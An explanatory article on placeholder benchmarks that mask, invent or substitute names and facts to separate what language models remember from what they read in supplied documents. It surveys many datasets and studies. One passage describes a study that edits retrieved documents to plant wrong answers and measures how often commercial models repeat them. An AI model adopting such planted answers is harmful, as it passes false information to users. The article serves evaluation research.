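# Placeholder benchmarks for telling what a language model remembers from what it reads

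## Why a correct answer does not show where it came from

In a placeholder benchmark, the tester replaces names or facts in a text before asking a language model questions about it. An ordinary test doesn't show whether the model got an answer from the text or remembered it from training, but replacing the details separates the two. The difference matters to anyone who runs a model over documents, because the documents are often new to the model or have changed since it was trained.

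### Memory, context and conflict

A language model learns by predicting text, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) come to hold many facts. Its *parametric knowledge*, or memory for short, is whatever it can state from those weights alone, with no document supplied. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, define it as the model's response to a question asked in isolation, right or wrong. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) uses a similar definition, partly because outsiders rarely have the training data and have to go by what a model produces unaided.

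In a *closed-book test*, a model answers a question without any document. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) run a careful version in *ParamMute*. They ask the model the same question several times, treat the most frequent answer as its belief, and drop the question if that answer makes up less than half of the replies.

*Context* is the text supplied with the question. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search component searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches in the model's prompt so that the model can answer from them.

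Suppose a company's staff handbook, public for years, gave employees 20 days of holiday, and a model learned that figure in training. The company then raises the allowance to 25 days and adds the new policy to the documents its staff assistant searches. When an employee asks how many days she has, the search finds the new policy, and the model has a *knowledge conflict* between the 25 in its context and the 20 in its memory. *Contextual faithfulness* means answering as the context does, so the faithful answer is 25. That answer is also accurate here, but if someone had mistyped the new policy as 52 days, the faithful answer would be 52, which is false. Bae and colleagues point out that programmers run into the same conflict when a library function changes after a model's training has ended and the user pastes in the new documentation.

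A model's memory often conflicts with a document even when the document is right. Huang and colleagues compared the answers a model gave without any documents with accurate documents from six public question sets. Among the questions they kept, the model's answer contradicted the document for about 44% of those from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and about 12% of those from TriviaQA.

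When the new policy conflicts with what the model remembers, an answer of 20 shows that the model did not get it from the new policy. If the company had never changed its policy, the policy and the model's memory would both give 20, and the answer would not show which one the model used. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) starts from the observation that when a text agrees with what a model already knows, it is hard to tell whether good answers reflect comprehension or memory.

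A citation does not show where an answer came from either. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from memory and then attached a document that matched. The output is the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call citations attached afterwards post-rationalised, and in their experiments up to 57% of citations were of that kind.

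### Two models with the same score

A little arithmetic shows how much a single score can hide. Suppose a model remembers a share *m* of the answers in a test, and reads the remaining ones correctly out of the documents at a rate *r*. Its score is then

score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*

Suppose model A remembers 60% of the answers and reads the rest correctly 80% of the time. It scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Model B remembers only 20% but reads the rest correctly 90% of the time, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. Both get 92%, although A's error rate is twice B's on the questions it has to read for. On new internal documents, where neither model remembers anything, A would drop to 80% and B to 90%.

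A single score can't show both how much a model remembers and how well it reads. A score of 92% also fits a model that remembers 90% of the answers and answers only 20% of the rest correctly by reading. Memory also makes the score less sensitive to reading ability. If both models improved their reading by ten percentage points, B's score would rise by eight points and A's by only four.

These values of *m* are plausible. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports closed-book accuracy for five models on several standard sets. Accuracy was mostly 25–32% on SQuAD, in the mid-30s on KILT-NQ, above 60% on TriviaQA, and between 73% and 92.8% on CounterFact, a collection of simple facts about well-known subjects. If a model reads answers correctly from the documents 80% of the time on every set, it would score about 86% on a set where it remembers 30% of the answers and 98% where it remembers 90%. Someone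 comparing those two scores could easily conclude that the documents in the second set were easier to read.

The obvious repair is to measure *m* with a closed-book test and solve for *r*, which gives *r* = (score − *m*)/(1 − *m*). This works only as well as the formula's assumptions, and they are strong:

- Whatever the model remembers is right.
- The model always uses its memory when it has one, whatever the document contains.

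Neither holds in general, and the failure of the second can produce absurd results. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a small Llama model on questions about well-known people and places. It got 83.7% right with no documents and 77.6% right with clean retrieved ones. Putting those figures into the formula gives a reading rate of minus 37%. What happened is fairly simple. The prompt told the model to answer only from the documents, and where the search had missed, the model replied that it lacked information, even on questions it could answer unaided. (The closed-book run needed a different prompt, and there were only 37 distinct questions, so the exact gap means little. But under the formula no gap in that direction is possible at all.)

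The formula also treats memory and reading as alternatives, but a model can combine them. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models correctly answered 35–62% of questions when the supplied text lacked the information needed to answer them. The paper attributes most of these correct answers to memory, but it also describes cases where an incomplete document fills a gap in what the model knows, and neither term in the formula covers those cases.

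The worst failure occurs when the document contradicts the model's memory, as in the holiday example. If the document is right, every remembered answer the model gives is an error, and a higher *m* lowers the score instead of raising it. Let *u* be the share of conflicts in which the model answers from memory, and assume that it otherwise reads at its usual rate. If every remembered answer conflicts with its document, the score becomes *r*(1 − *um*). The table gives the results for the two models.

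| | Document agrees with memory | Document contradicts memory, model always follows memory | Document contradicts memory, model always follows document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (*m* = 0.6, *r* = 0.8) | 92% | 32% | 80% |
| Model B (*m* = 0.2, *r* = 0.9) | 92% | 72% | 90% |

Two models that looked the same are now up to 40 points apart. The original 92% also gave no information about a third unknown, *u*, which may vary even within a single model. Bae and colleagues found that when a prompt contradicted what small Llama models remembered, the models mostly answered from memory about national capitals but mostly followed the prompt about Olympic medallists, presumably because capitals appear far more often in training data.

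### Why "use only the document" is not enough

Telling a model to ignore what it knows reduces how much it draws on memory. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models short factual statements about a topic and asked for a description. With longer lists of statements, roughly 30% of what the models wrote came from outside the list. Given a few facts about the Boeing 717's engines and seats, GPT-4o added the plane's passenger capacity. When told to use "the provided context only", the models included very little outside material. Basmov and colleagues also found that an explicit instruction to disregard world knowledge improved results but did not remove the influence of memory. Both studies used models that are now old.

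Newer models still sometimes give answers that are missing from the text they were told to rely on. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 open-weight models, counting the thinking and non-thinking modes of a model separately. They paired each question with two versions of a text, one containing the answer and one with the key information removed. In one pair, the full text gives 1852 as the year Massachusetts made schooling compulsory, and the cut text omits the year. The prompt told the models to use only the text and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient. Most models tended to answer anyway. When the key information was missing, they still answered between 5.8% and 14.7% of the questions correctly, averaged by model family.

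That last figure can overstate or understate how much the model relies on memory. Some of the questions ask for a comparison, where a guess has a fair chance of being right and would be counted as memory. The figure also misses cases where the model remembers the answer but replies "I don't know", as the prompt asks. In an extreme case from Fasolino's experiment, the model, given three true but off-topic passages and told to stick to them, refused to answer in all 147 runs. That result alone would suggest that the model knew none of the answers, but it scored 83.7% with no documents.

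So the result also depends on how well the model follows the instruction and how readily it refuses, and both vary a lot for reasons that have little to do with memory or reading. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B refused 48% of the time when the text contained the answer. Qwen3.5-27B answered 30% of the unanswerable questions with its thinking mode off and 54% with it on, although turning it on adds no facts to the weights. Across the Qwen3.5 family, thinking raised the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer but slightly lowered the share that got the correct one, so the extra answers look more like guesses than memories.

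Even perfect obedience would be hard to verify, because a remembered answer that agrees with the document looks the same as one taken from it. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this by comparing an instruction to treat the documents as the main authority, even where they seem mistaken, with an instruction to let prior knowledge override them in a conflict. For seven commercial models on TriviaQA, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the choice of instruction changed average accuracy on unaltered documents by 0.1 points. The researchers then edited each document to support a particular wrong answer and looked at the questions that each model had answered correctly without documents. On these questions, the models gave the planted answer about 12 percentage points more often when told to put the documents first. For GPT-5.6, the rate rose from roughly 8% to roughly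 20%.

An evaluator with only the unaltered documents would have seen no difference between the two policies. The instruction to trust the document even when it looked wrong was mostly ineffective, since GPT-5.6 gave the document's answer only about 20% of the time. The other replies may not all have come from memory, because a model can also refuse or make some other mistake.

### Replacing what the model could remember

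What does help is changing the text so that memory and document can no longer agree. Basmov and colleagues have a compact example. They start from the sentence "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights" and the question of what she fought for. A model can answer without a glance at the sentence. In one altered version the sentence has her fighting for immigrants' rights, so that the remembered answer is now visibly wrong. In another, the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, and the question is about the Zogloxians. No model has learned anything about them, because Basmov and colleagues made them up. (Testers can also use meaningless labels, or leave blanks to refill with new values for each test.)

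Each version had 50 questions. On the unaltered sentences, all the models had perfect or near-perfect scores, which does not show whether they read the answers or remembered them. On the contradicting ones, GPT-3.5 and, with one of two prompts, GPT-4 fell below 70 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the expected answer. On the invented ones, every model was close to perfect again, so the models could read sentences this simple, and the conflict with what they remembered caused the lower scores. Most of the errors were refusals and only a few were remembered answers, so a low score on contradicting text does not by itself prove that a model answered from memory.

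The two alterations therefore support different conclusions. With an invented name, *m* is zero and the score is *r*, which is 80% for model A and 90% for model B. This score measures how well the model reads without help from memory, and the drop from the original version (12 points for A, 2 for B) estimates how much memory had contributed. With a changed answer, the number of times the model gives the old answer despite the text is direct evidence of memory overriding the document. Both interpretations assume that the altered text is as hard as the original and that nothing left in it lets the model recognize the original.

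## Four kinds of replacement and what each one tests

Placeholder benchmarks use four kinds of replacement, including the two that Basmov and colleagues tried. The table applies each to the same passage about Marie Curie, whose childhood in Warsaw almost any large language model will remember.

| Version | Passage | Question | Answer in the passage | Answer in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and studied physics in Paris. | Where did Marie Curie grow up? | Warsaw | Warsaw |
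| Opaque markers | @entity1 grew up in @entity2 and studied physics in @entity3. | Where did @entity1 grow up? | @entity2 | None |
| Invented names | Irena Valtosk grew up in Dremmova and studied physics in Quessard. | Where did Irena Valtosk grow up? | Dremmova | None |
| Substituted real answer | Marie Curie grew up in Lisbon and studied physics in Paris. | Where did Marie Curie grow up? | Lisbon | Warsaw |
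| Value slot, filled three times | Marie Curie grew up in [Lisbon / Oslo / Prague] and studied physics in Paris. | Where did Marie Curie grow up? | Lisbon, then Oslo, then Prague | Warsaw every time |

### Reading without memory and reading against it

An *opaque marker* is a label with no meaning of its own, such as @entity1. The model remembers nothing about it, so it can only answer from the passage or guess. An *invented name*, such as Irena Valtosk, is a plausible name of the right type that belongs to no real person or thing. Memory is just as useless for questions about it. SynthWorlds, for example, pairs documents about real entities with matching documents that use invented names.

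A *substituted real answer* is another real entity of the same type that replaces the true answer in the text. Longpre and colleagues tested models this way in 2021. Suppose the text is changed to say that Marie Curie was born in Lisbon instead of Warsaw. The question still names Curie, so the model still has its memories of her, which now contradict the text. "Warsaw" is the *original answer*, which the text gave before the replacement, and "Lisbon" is the *substitute answer*, which the altered text supports.

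A *value slot* is a blank that replaces a fact about a real entity in a document. The tester fills it at test time with one of several candidate values, as in PRGB, a benchmark for RAG systems. As with a substituted answer, the answer the model remembers is wrong, but here the tester can try several values. A model might accept Prague, which is fairly close to Warsaw, more readily than Lisbon, and three fills would show whether the result depends on the city. The tester can also put Warsaw back for comparison.

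So markers and invented names test reading without help from memory, while substituted answers and value slots test reading against memory. The two tests can give very different scores for the same model. Take model A from the earlier example (*m* = 0.6, *r* = 0.8), which scores 80% with invented names. Suppose it scores 56% with substituted answers. Under the formula for conflicts, 0.8 × (1 − 0.6*u*) = 0.56, so *u* = 0.5, and the model answered from memory in half of the conflicts. Someone who ran only the substituted version could not tell this model from one that never uses its memory and simply reads badly, at 56%. (The calculation also counts refusals as memory, so it is safer to count the original answers directly.)

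Replacing only some of the names mixes the two tests. *MemoReason* (2026) found that accuracy fell as the share of replaced names rose towards half, then partly recovered as more were replaced.

Markers remove more clues than invented names do, including some that a reader would normally be entitled to use. "Irena Valtosk" is recognizably a person and probably a woman, and "Dremmova" sounds like a place, but @entity1 could be a person, a company or a river until the rest of the sentence makes it clear. Text with markers also looks less like the text a model processes in practice.

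### Markers in news stories

Opaque markers are the oldest of the four kinds in large-scale testing. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, wanted enough questions to train neural networks to read, but the available sets had only hundreds of documents. CNN and the Daily Mail both summarized their online articles in a few bullet points, so the researchers made questions about each article by blanking out one name in a bullet point. They got roughly a million questions this way, from about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, without writing any themselves.

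One of the articles reports that the BBC producer Oisin Tymon would not press charges against the television host Jeremy Clarkson, who had allegedly struck him, and the question blanks out Tymon's name. Anyone who had followed the story could answer without the article. Hermann and colleagues also worried about a cruder kind of memory, and gave the example of a Daily Mail headline about a "hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". A program that has only counted which words follow which in the Daily Mail will fill in "cancer".

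Their remedy had three steps:

1. A coreference program, which works out which expressions refer to the same thing, groups the mentions of each entity. "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" go together.
2. Every mention in a group gets the same marker, in the article and in the question. Clarkson becomes ent212 and Tymon becomes ent193.
3. The markers are reshuffled every time the software loads the example, so Clarkson has a different number on the next pass.

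The reshuffling matters because the networks trained on these same stories. If Clarkson had been ent212 throughout, a network could have learned what ent212 tends to do, just as it could have learned about Clarkson by name.

A model can guess some of the answers in Hermann and colleagues' data without understanding the article, because news stories mention their main characters often. The most frequent entity in the article was the correct answer for 30.5% of the CNN questions and 25.6% of the Daily Mail ones. Articles contain about 26 entities on average, so a random pick would be right around 4% of the time. Hermann and colleagues were nearly right that the only remaining strategy was to use the article, but these guesses mean that scores on their data don't purely measure reading comprehension, as they had concluded.

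The second half fared worse. A year later, *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) tested a conventional classifier that used eight types of clue, such as how often an entity appears and whether the words next to it match the words next to the blank. It scored 67.9% on the CNN test questions, compared with 63.8% for the best neural network from the original paper. Matching neighbouring words was the most useful clue by a clear margin, and without it accuracy on the development questions dropped from 67.1% to 60.5%.

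They then went through 100 of the CNN questions by hand:

| What the question required | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Finding nearly the same words in the article | 13 |
| Recognizing a paraphrase in a single sentence | 41 |
| Inferring the answer from a partial clue | 19 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 |
| Could not be answered because of a coreference error | 8 |
| Too ambiguous or hard for a person to answer confidently | 17 |

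Only two questions required more than one sentence from the article, so a high score was no evidence that a system could follow a whole article. A quarter of the questions had no answer that a careful reader could be confident of, which put the practical ceiling at around 75%. Chen and colleagues' neural network scored 73.6% on the CNN test set, and they believed that it and its competitors had nearly reached that ceiling.

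The masking itself caused some of the damage. In one question, a rapper cancels a show for a group labelled @entity280, but the article calls the same group @entity249 because the coreference program failed to connect the two mentions. Real names would have made the link easy to see. Chen and colleagues also found that some masked items were very hard or impossible for people, who could no longer use their knowledge of the world.

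Masking with markers can remove the effect of memory and still leave a poor measure of reading. The value of *r* it gives is too low if masking errors have made questions unanswerable, and it is weak evidence about harder reading if the questions can be answered from a single sentence. The way the markers are numbered can also affect scores. When Chen and colleagues renumbered them in order of first appearance, their network's accuracy rose by somewhat less than a percentage point on each set, although the text contained the same information.

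Software for finding names still makes mistakes. For *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), researchers masked the names in a large body of text and trained models on it, to produce models with little factual memory. Their name-recognition program missed 10–13% of the mentions. They judged this acceptable because the missed names were more often obscure and the trained models scored close to chance on closed-book questions. Missed mentions matter more in a benchmark, where a single one can reveal the answer to a question, but a benchmark is also small enough to check by hand. The researchers also point out that a description can identify an entity without naming it. If the Curie passage had added that @entity1 won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry, the marker would not have hidden her identity, because she is the only person to have won both.

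### Masked WikiHop

The next important marker test covers questions that require several documents. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl et al., 2017) introduced WikiHop, in which a model gets a subject, a relation such as "country", a list of candidate answers and a set of Wikipedia passages. One passage might place a park in Mumbai, and another might place Mumbai in India.

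Some answers were correct so often that a program could do well without reading. Welbl and colleagues had already limited each answer to 0.1% of the questions, but a program that always chose the candidate most often correct in training for that type of question still scored 38.8%, against 11.5% for random choice. They therefore made a masked version that replaces each candidate answer with one of 100 markers wherever it occurs. A candidate keeps its marker within a question but generally gets a different one in the next. On this version, the same program scored 12.0% and random choice scored 12.2%.

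Masking had done its job, but it also changed how hard the questions were:

| System | WikiHop, real names | WikiHop, masked | MedHop, real names | MedHop, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent training answer | 38.8% | 12.0% | 58.4% | 10.4% |
| FastQA (neural network) | 25.7% | 35.8% | 23.1% | 31.3% |
| BiDAF (neural network) | 42.9% | 54.5% | 47.8% | 33.7% |

Masking raised BiDAF's score by 11.6 points on WikiHop but lowered it by 14.1 on MedHop, a companion dataset about drug interactions. Welbl and colleagues explain the gain by noting that both networks answered by selecting a stretch of text, and a single marker is easier to select than a name of several words. The drug names in MedHop were already single-word codes, so masking did not make them easier to select.

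Markers also remove part of the reading task. A reader of ordinary text may have to work out that "Britain" and "the UK" are the same country, but *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018) points out that every mention in masked WikiHop has one unambiguous form.

The difference between a real-name score and a masked score therefore does not measure memory alone. If it did, BiDAF's rise on WikiHop when names were masked would mean that memory harmed the network's performance.

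Masked WikiHop would also be a poor test of a current model's memory, because it masks only the candidate answers. In the paper's example, "Mumbai is the most populous city in MASK7", any model that has learned where Mumbai is can infer what MASK7 stands for. This hardly mattered in 2017, because BiDAF and FastQA had far less general knowledge.

### AnonyRAG: markers for retrieval systems

Dong, An and colleagues (2025) use markers in *Youtu-GraphRAG*. Their system, a form of RAG, turns documents into a graph of entities and relations, then searches the graph. They wanted to compare it with other systems on questions the underlying model could not answer from memory, which is difficult with the usual test sets. On one set built from textbooks, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.9% with no documents and 71.8% with ordinary RAG, so the documents added less than a percentage point.

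The AnonyRAG benchmark is built from two novels in Chinese, *Water Margin* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and two in English, *Moby-Dick* and *Middlemarch*. A DeepSeek model picked out entities such as people and places, and numbered labels replaced them in the text. Each label keeps the entity's type, so Queequeg, the harpooner in *Moby-Dick*, becomes PERSON#200. DeepSeek then wrote questions and answers modelled on questions from two existing multi-document sets, and the same labels replaced the entities in those too.

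Unlike the CNN markers, these labels stay the same for every question. A retrieval system has to match the label in a question with the same label in thousands of passages, so reshuffling for every question would mean masking and indexing the whole collection again. But if the masked novels and their answers enter a model's training data, the model can learn that PERSON#200 is Queequeg, and the label no longer hides the character's identity.

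The finished benchmark has 1,397 questions, of which 294 are multiple-choice. The other 1,103 belong to a task that Dong and colleagues call anonymity reversion. The model receives a masked question together with its masked answer and must restore the original names. One question concerns PERSON#200's story about a wedding feast, and in the answer PERSON#588 mistakes a punchbowl for a finger-glass. The model should identify PERSON#200 as Queequeg and PERSON#588 as the captain.

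A question whose answer is "Queequeg" is odd in a benchmark meant to exclude memory. If the masking is complete, the name appears nowhere in the collection, so the model has to recognize the scene and remember who was in it. Retrieved passages can still help by giving the model more of the plot to recognize, but then the score reflects both memory and reading.

The results suggest that models can do this fairly often. With DeepSeek-V3 and 20 retrieved passages, Youtu-GraphRAG scored 43.3% on the 709 English questions, of which 181 are multiple-choice. Even if it answered all of those correctly, it would need about 126 correct reversions on the other 528, or 24%, to reach its score. The same calculation for the Chinese novels gives at least 32%. Either some of the original names survived in the masked text, or the model often worked out which names the markers had replaced. In both cases the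 markers hid less than they appeared to, at least for books this famous.

The closed-book scores seem to point the other way. DeepSeek-V3 had these results without any documents:

| Question set | Source | Names | Closed-book score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG-Bench | Textbooks | Real | 70.9% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | Real | 53.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Wikipedia | Real | 41.6% |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia | Real | 25.7% |
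| AnonyRAG, Chinese | Novels | Masked | 9.6% |
| AnonyRAG, English | Novels | Masked | 8.2% |

The drop from 53.7% to 8.2% doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the scores come from different datasets and AnonyRAG is not a masked version of any of the others. Scores on the four sets with real names differ by up to 45 points, more than twice the gap between MuSiQue and either AnonyRAG set. The tasks differ too, since most AnonyRAG questions ask for the names behind several labels at once. Dong and colleagues also put the questions through what they call zero-shot filtering, which checked how models did on them without examples. If that step removed questions that a model could answer unaided, it lowered the closed-book scores directly.

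Masking very probably accounts for part of the drop. Dong and colleagues show both forms of one question, which asks what a reaction to Queequeg's smoking in bed reveals. DeepSeek answered it correctly with the real names and asked for more context when the names were masked. Running the whole set in both forms would have measured the effect. The low scores show that a model gets little from the masked questions alone, but not how much it can recognize once it has the passages. On the English set, random guessing on the four-option multiple-choice questions would alone earn about six of the eight points.

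### Tests that need no replacement

Another way to keep memory from affecting the answers is to ask about things the model never learned. This avoids the damage that masking can do to a text, but such a test usually becomes less reliable over time.

*Rare facts* take the least work to use. PopQA, for instance, includes questions about entities that few people look up. Models remember less about such entities, so their answers depend more on the documents. But they still remember some of these facts, and that share is likely to grow as models and their training data do. A tester would have to repeat the closed-book test for every new model and discard the questions it can now answer, so two models may no longer be tested on the same questions.

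*Events after training* are useful because the model starts with almost no memory of the answers, but this advantage ends as soon as developers train on newer text. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by giving GPT-4 Turbo weekly multiple-choice news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024 without any documents. The model did better on the older quizzes. Its accuracy fell sharply for news from around March 2023, although its stated training cutoff was December 2023, so a published cutoff date is only a rough guide. On news from after its training, it still beat the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because common sense rules some of them out. Replacing old questions with new ones keeps such a test current but makes scores hard to compare from year to year. Recent news also involves real people and companies, so a model may have outdated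 memories that conflict with the article. The test then measures a mix of how well the model reads without relevant memories and how well it reads when its memories conflict with the text.

*Newly written fiction* removes the real entities. For *RepLiQA* (2024), Monteiro, Noël and colleagues had a contractor hire people to write 17,954 documents about imaginary people and places. Each document is about 1,000 words long, and most are in the style of local news or company papers. Other workers wrote five questions per document from a summary, without seeing the document. About a fifth of the questions turned out to have no answer in the text, so they can test whether a model admits that. Every model the researchers compared on both sets did better on TriviaQA, whose documents come from Wikipedia, than on RepLiQA. They took this as a hint that models rely on memory, but the comparison has the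 same weakness as AnonyRAG's, since the two sets differ in much more than whether a model has seen the material.

Monteiro and colleagues divided RepLiQA into five parts and scheduled their release between June 2024 and June 2025, so that some of the material would stay unseen for longer. They treated the first part as possibly leaked before its release, because they had sent it to commercial models for testing. The last part was scheduled for release well over a year ago, so a current model could have trained on all of it. Making a replacement would take a lot of work. At 1 to 1.5 hours per document, the original took roughly 18,000 to 27,000 hours, not counting research.

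NeoQA uses 15 fictional storylines of ten events each, and 1,800 news articles about them, all written by GPT-4o. Glockner and colleagues saw that a model asked for fictional news might retell a real story with the names changed, and that remembering the real events would then help the model being tested. To guard against this, they compared the names with Wikipedia and had GPT-4o propose several incompatible continuations after each event, from which they chose one at random. They also discarded the 42.5% of generated questions that GPT-4o could not answer from the facts it was supposed to have based them on.

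The NeoQA paper expects the dataset to remain reliable for future models. The dataset was released in encrypted form to keep it out of training data, which should prevent accidental collection from the web. But anyone who tests a commercial model on it has to send the decrypted text to the company that runs the model, so I still expect it to become less reliable, though more slowly than news does. By the strict standard that Monteiro and colleagues applied to RepLiQA, the text was exposed from the start, because a commercial model wrote it.

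Replacement lets a tester easily draw new markers, invented names or slot values whenever the old ones may have leaked. It also leaves an original to compare with. Fiction written from scratch can show how well a model reads, but without a real-name version it can't show how much memory normally adds.

### Matching the replacement to the purpose

| What the tester wants to know | What to use | Main thing to watch |
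|---|---|---|
| How well the model reads ordinary-looking text without help from memory | Invented names | Descriptions that still identify the original |
| Whether it can follow who did what when names give no clues at all | Opaque markers, reshuffled for each question | Masking errors, and labels that make the task easier or harder |
| How much memory adds to a score on real documents | The same documents with real and with invented names | Any other difference between the two versions |
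| Whether it follows a document that contradicts its memory | Substituted real answers | Whether the model knew the original answer in the first place |
| Whether its answer changes whenever the document does, in a test meant for repeated use | Value slots | Values that do not fit the rest of the document |
| Whether it can recognize a masked text | Opaque markers, with the model asked to restore the names | A high score, which means that the masking failed |
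| How well it reads complete documents that nobody has altered | New fiction | The release date, and who has already received the text |

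## Testing whether the model follows a document that contradicts its memory

A substituted answer can only conflict with something the model remembers, so the test has to start before the model gets a document. With the Marie Curie passage, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Ask "Where did Marie Curie grow up?" several times without any document, and treat the most frequent answer as the model's belief.
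2. Keep the question only if the model gives that answer consistently and it matches the answer in the document.
3. Replace the answer with another of the same type wherever it occurs in the document, so that Warsaw becomes Lisbon. (PRGB repeats this step with several values.)
4. Ask the question again with the altered document in the prompt.
5. Sort the replies into the substitute answer (Lisbon), the original answer (Warsaw) and "other", which covers everything else, such as Madrid or a refusal.

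The altered document has to keep Curie's name, because the model associates what it remembers about her with that name. MemoReason's partly replaced documents are therefore less suitable here. It also helps to ask the question once with the unaltered document. If the model can't find Warsaw in the original passage, its failure to find Lisbon in the altered one is only weak evidence that the conflict with its memory caused the failure.

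The second step can remove a large part of a question set. Huang and colleagues required the same answer in at least three of five replies, and 62% of 52,682 questions from six public sets passed. The pass rate ranged from 30% for NewsQA to 85% for TriviaQA.

### Why the closed-book test comes first

Suppose a tester skips the first two steps and simply alters every document. The model can only fall back on the original answer if it remembers it, so the share of original answers is *m* × *u*, where *m* is the share of answers it remembers and *u* is how often it sticks to them in a conflict. Here are two models that are equally stubborn (*u* = 0.5) but know different amounts:

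| | Remembers 30% of the answers | Remembers 90% of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers, all questions | 15% | 45% |
| Original answers, only questions the model remembers | 50% | 50% |

Without the closed-book test, the model that has memorized more facts appears three times as likely to favor its memory over the document. Someone choosing a model for document work might then pick the other one, mistaking its smaller store of memorized facts for a greater tendency to follow documents.

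With some question sets, most altered passages would not contradict a correct memory. Closed-book accuracy on SQuAD was mostly 25–32% in *When Context Misleads*, so a similar model would not remember the correct answer to roughly 70% of the questions. If it remembers a wrong answer instead, that answer differs from the original one, and the sorting step classifies it as "other".

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open-weight models a false statement followed by a question about the same fact. They also asked the question without the false statement, to check whether the models knew the answer. Some of the smaller models almost never named a book's real author after reading a false one. However, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0% of the time even without the false statement, so they had no memory of the author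 for the text to contradict.

A question can show how a model handles a conflict only if the model answers it consistently from memory. Huang and colleagues grouped questions by how many of the five closed-book replies agreed. Where all five differed, the model gave its "remembered" answer in only 3% of conflicts, and the rate rose with agreement. Part of that rise is built into the measure, because when all five replies differ, only one counts as the remembered answer, and repeating any of the other four isn't counted as answering from memory.

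### The original substitution tests

The method goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They used software to find questions whose answers were people, dates, numbers, organizations or locations, then replaced those answers in the accompanying passages. For example, the original answer to the question of whom you meet at the gates of heaven is Saint Peter.

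| Kind of substitution | Where the new answer comes from | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Answers of the same type in the same question set | Mary Quant | How the model handles an ordinary conflict |
| Popularity | Entities of the same type, chosen by Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | Whether a famous substitute is easier to accept |
| Type swap | Answers of a different type | The United Nations | How the model reacts to nonsense |
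| Alias | Other names for the same entity | Simon Peter | Whether a harmless edit upsets the model |

The alias version contains no conflict, so it works as a control. The model still gave neither name on it at least 15% of the time, although it had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit. Some wrong answers on the other versions probably also come from the editing rather than from memory.

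To summarize the replies, Longpre and colleagues introduced the *memorisation ratio*:

memorisation ratio = *p*<sub>original</sub> / (*p*<sub>original</sub> + *p*<sub>substitute</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>original</sub> and *p*<sub>substitute</sub> are the shares of replies that give the original and the substitute answer. If 100 questions produce 20 original answers, 50 substitute answers and 30 others, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out the 30 others, and such replies can be the majority. When Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B texts with several false facts each, 13.5% of its replies matched memory and 4.5% matched the text, so the ratio was 75% but covered only 18% of the replies.

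Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a Google language model. They trained it to answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and gave it one retrieved passage with each question. They kept only the questions that T5 answered correctly with the unaltered passage. T5 could pass this filter by reading the answer in the passage without having known it beforehand, and the results suggest that it often did. The memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not.

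The ratio also rose with model size. On questions with familiar answers, it went from under 15% for the smallest T5 model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion. Larger models may rely on their memory more, or they may have memorized more of the answers. Distinguishing these explanations would require a closed-book test.

Another cause was the quality of the passages used in training. Longpre and colleagues trained versions of the model on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often, and the ratio went up. A model that keeps getting useless passages in training has to learn to answer without them. When they added passages with substituted answers to the training data, the ratio on training questions dropped from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. So a developer can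 train a model to do well on this kind of test, and the training may also help with ordinary reading.

They also read 40 of the "other" replies to corpus substitutions. Almost half did not appear in the passage. For example, when "Chile" was substituted as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another 20% were variants of the original or substitute answer that exact-match scoring had rejected, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". The edited passages were sometimes at fault too. People asked to mark the answer chose the substitute 82% of the time in edited passages, and the right answer 91% of the time in unaltered ones.

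### Faithfulness-QA: 99,094 substitutions

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) automated the swap on a much larger scale. Its program first collected 76,953 names, dates and numbers from SQuAD's passages and sorted them into eight types. It then went through 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA. Where the answer was a named entity, the program replaced it throughout the passage with one from the collection of the same type and similar length. This produced 99,094 altered items in about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer. Most of the rejected questions had answers that weren't named entities, so few answers in the set are descriptions or explanations.

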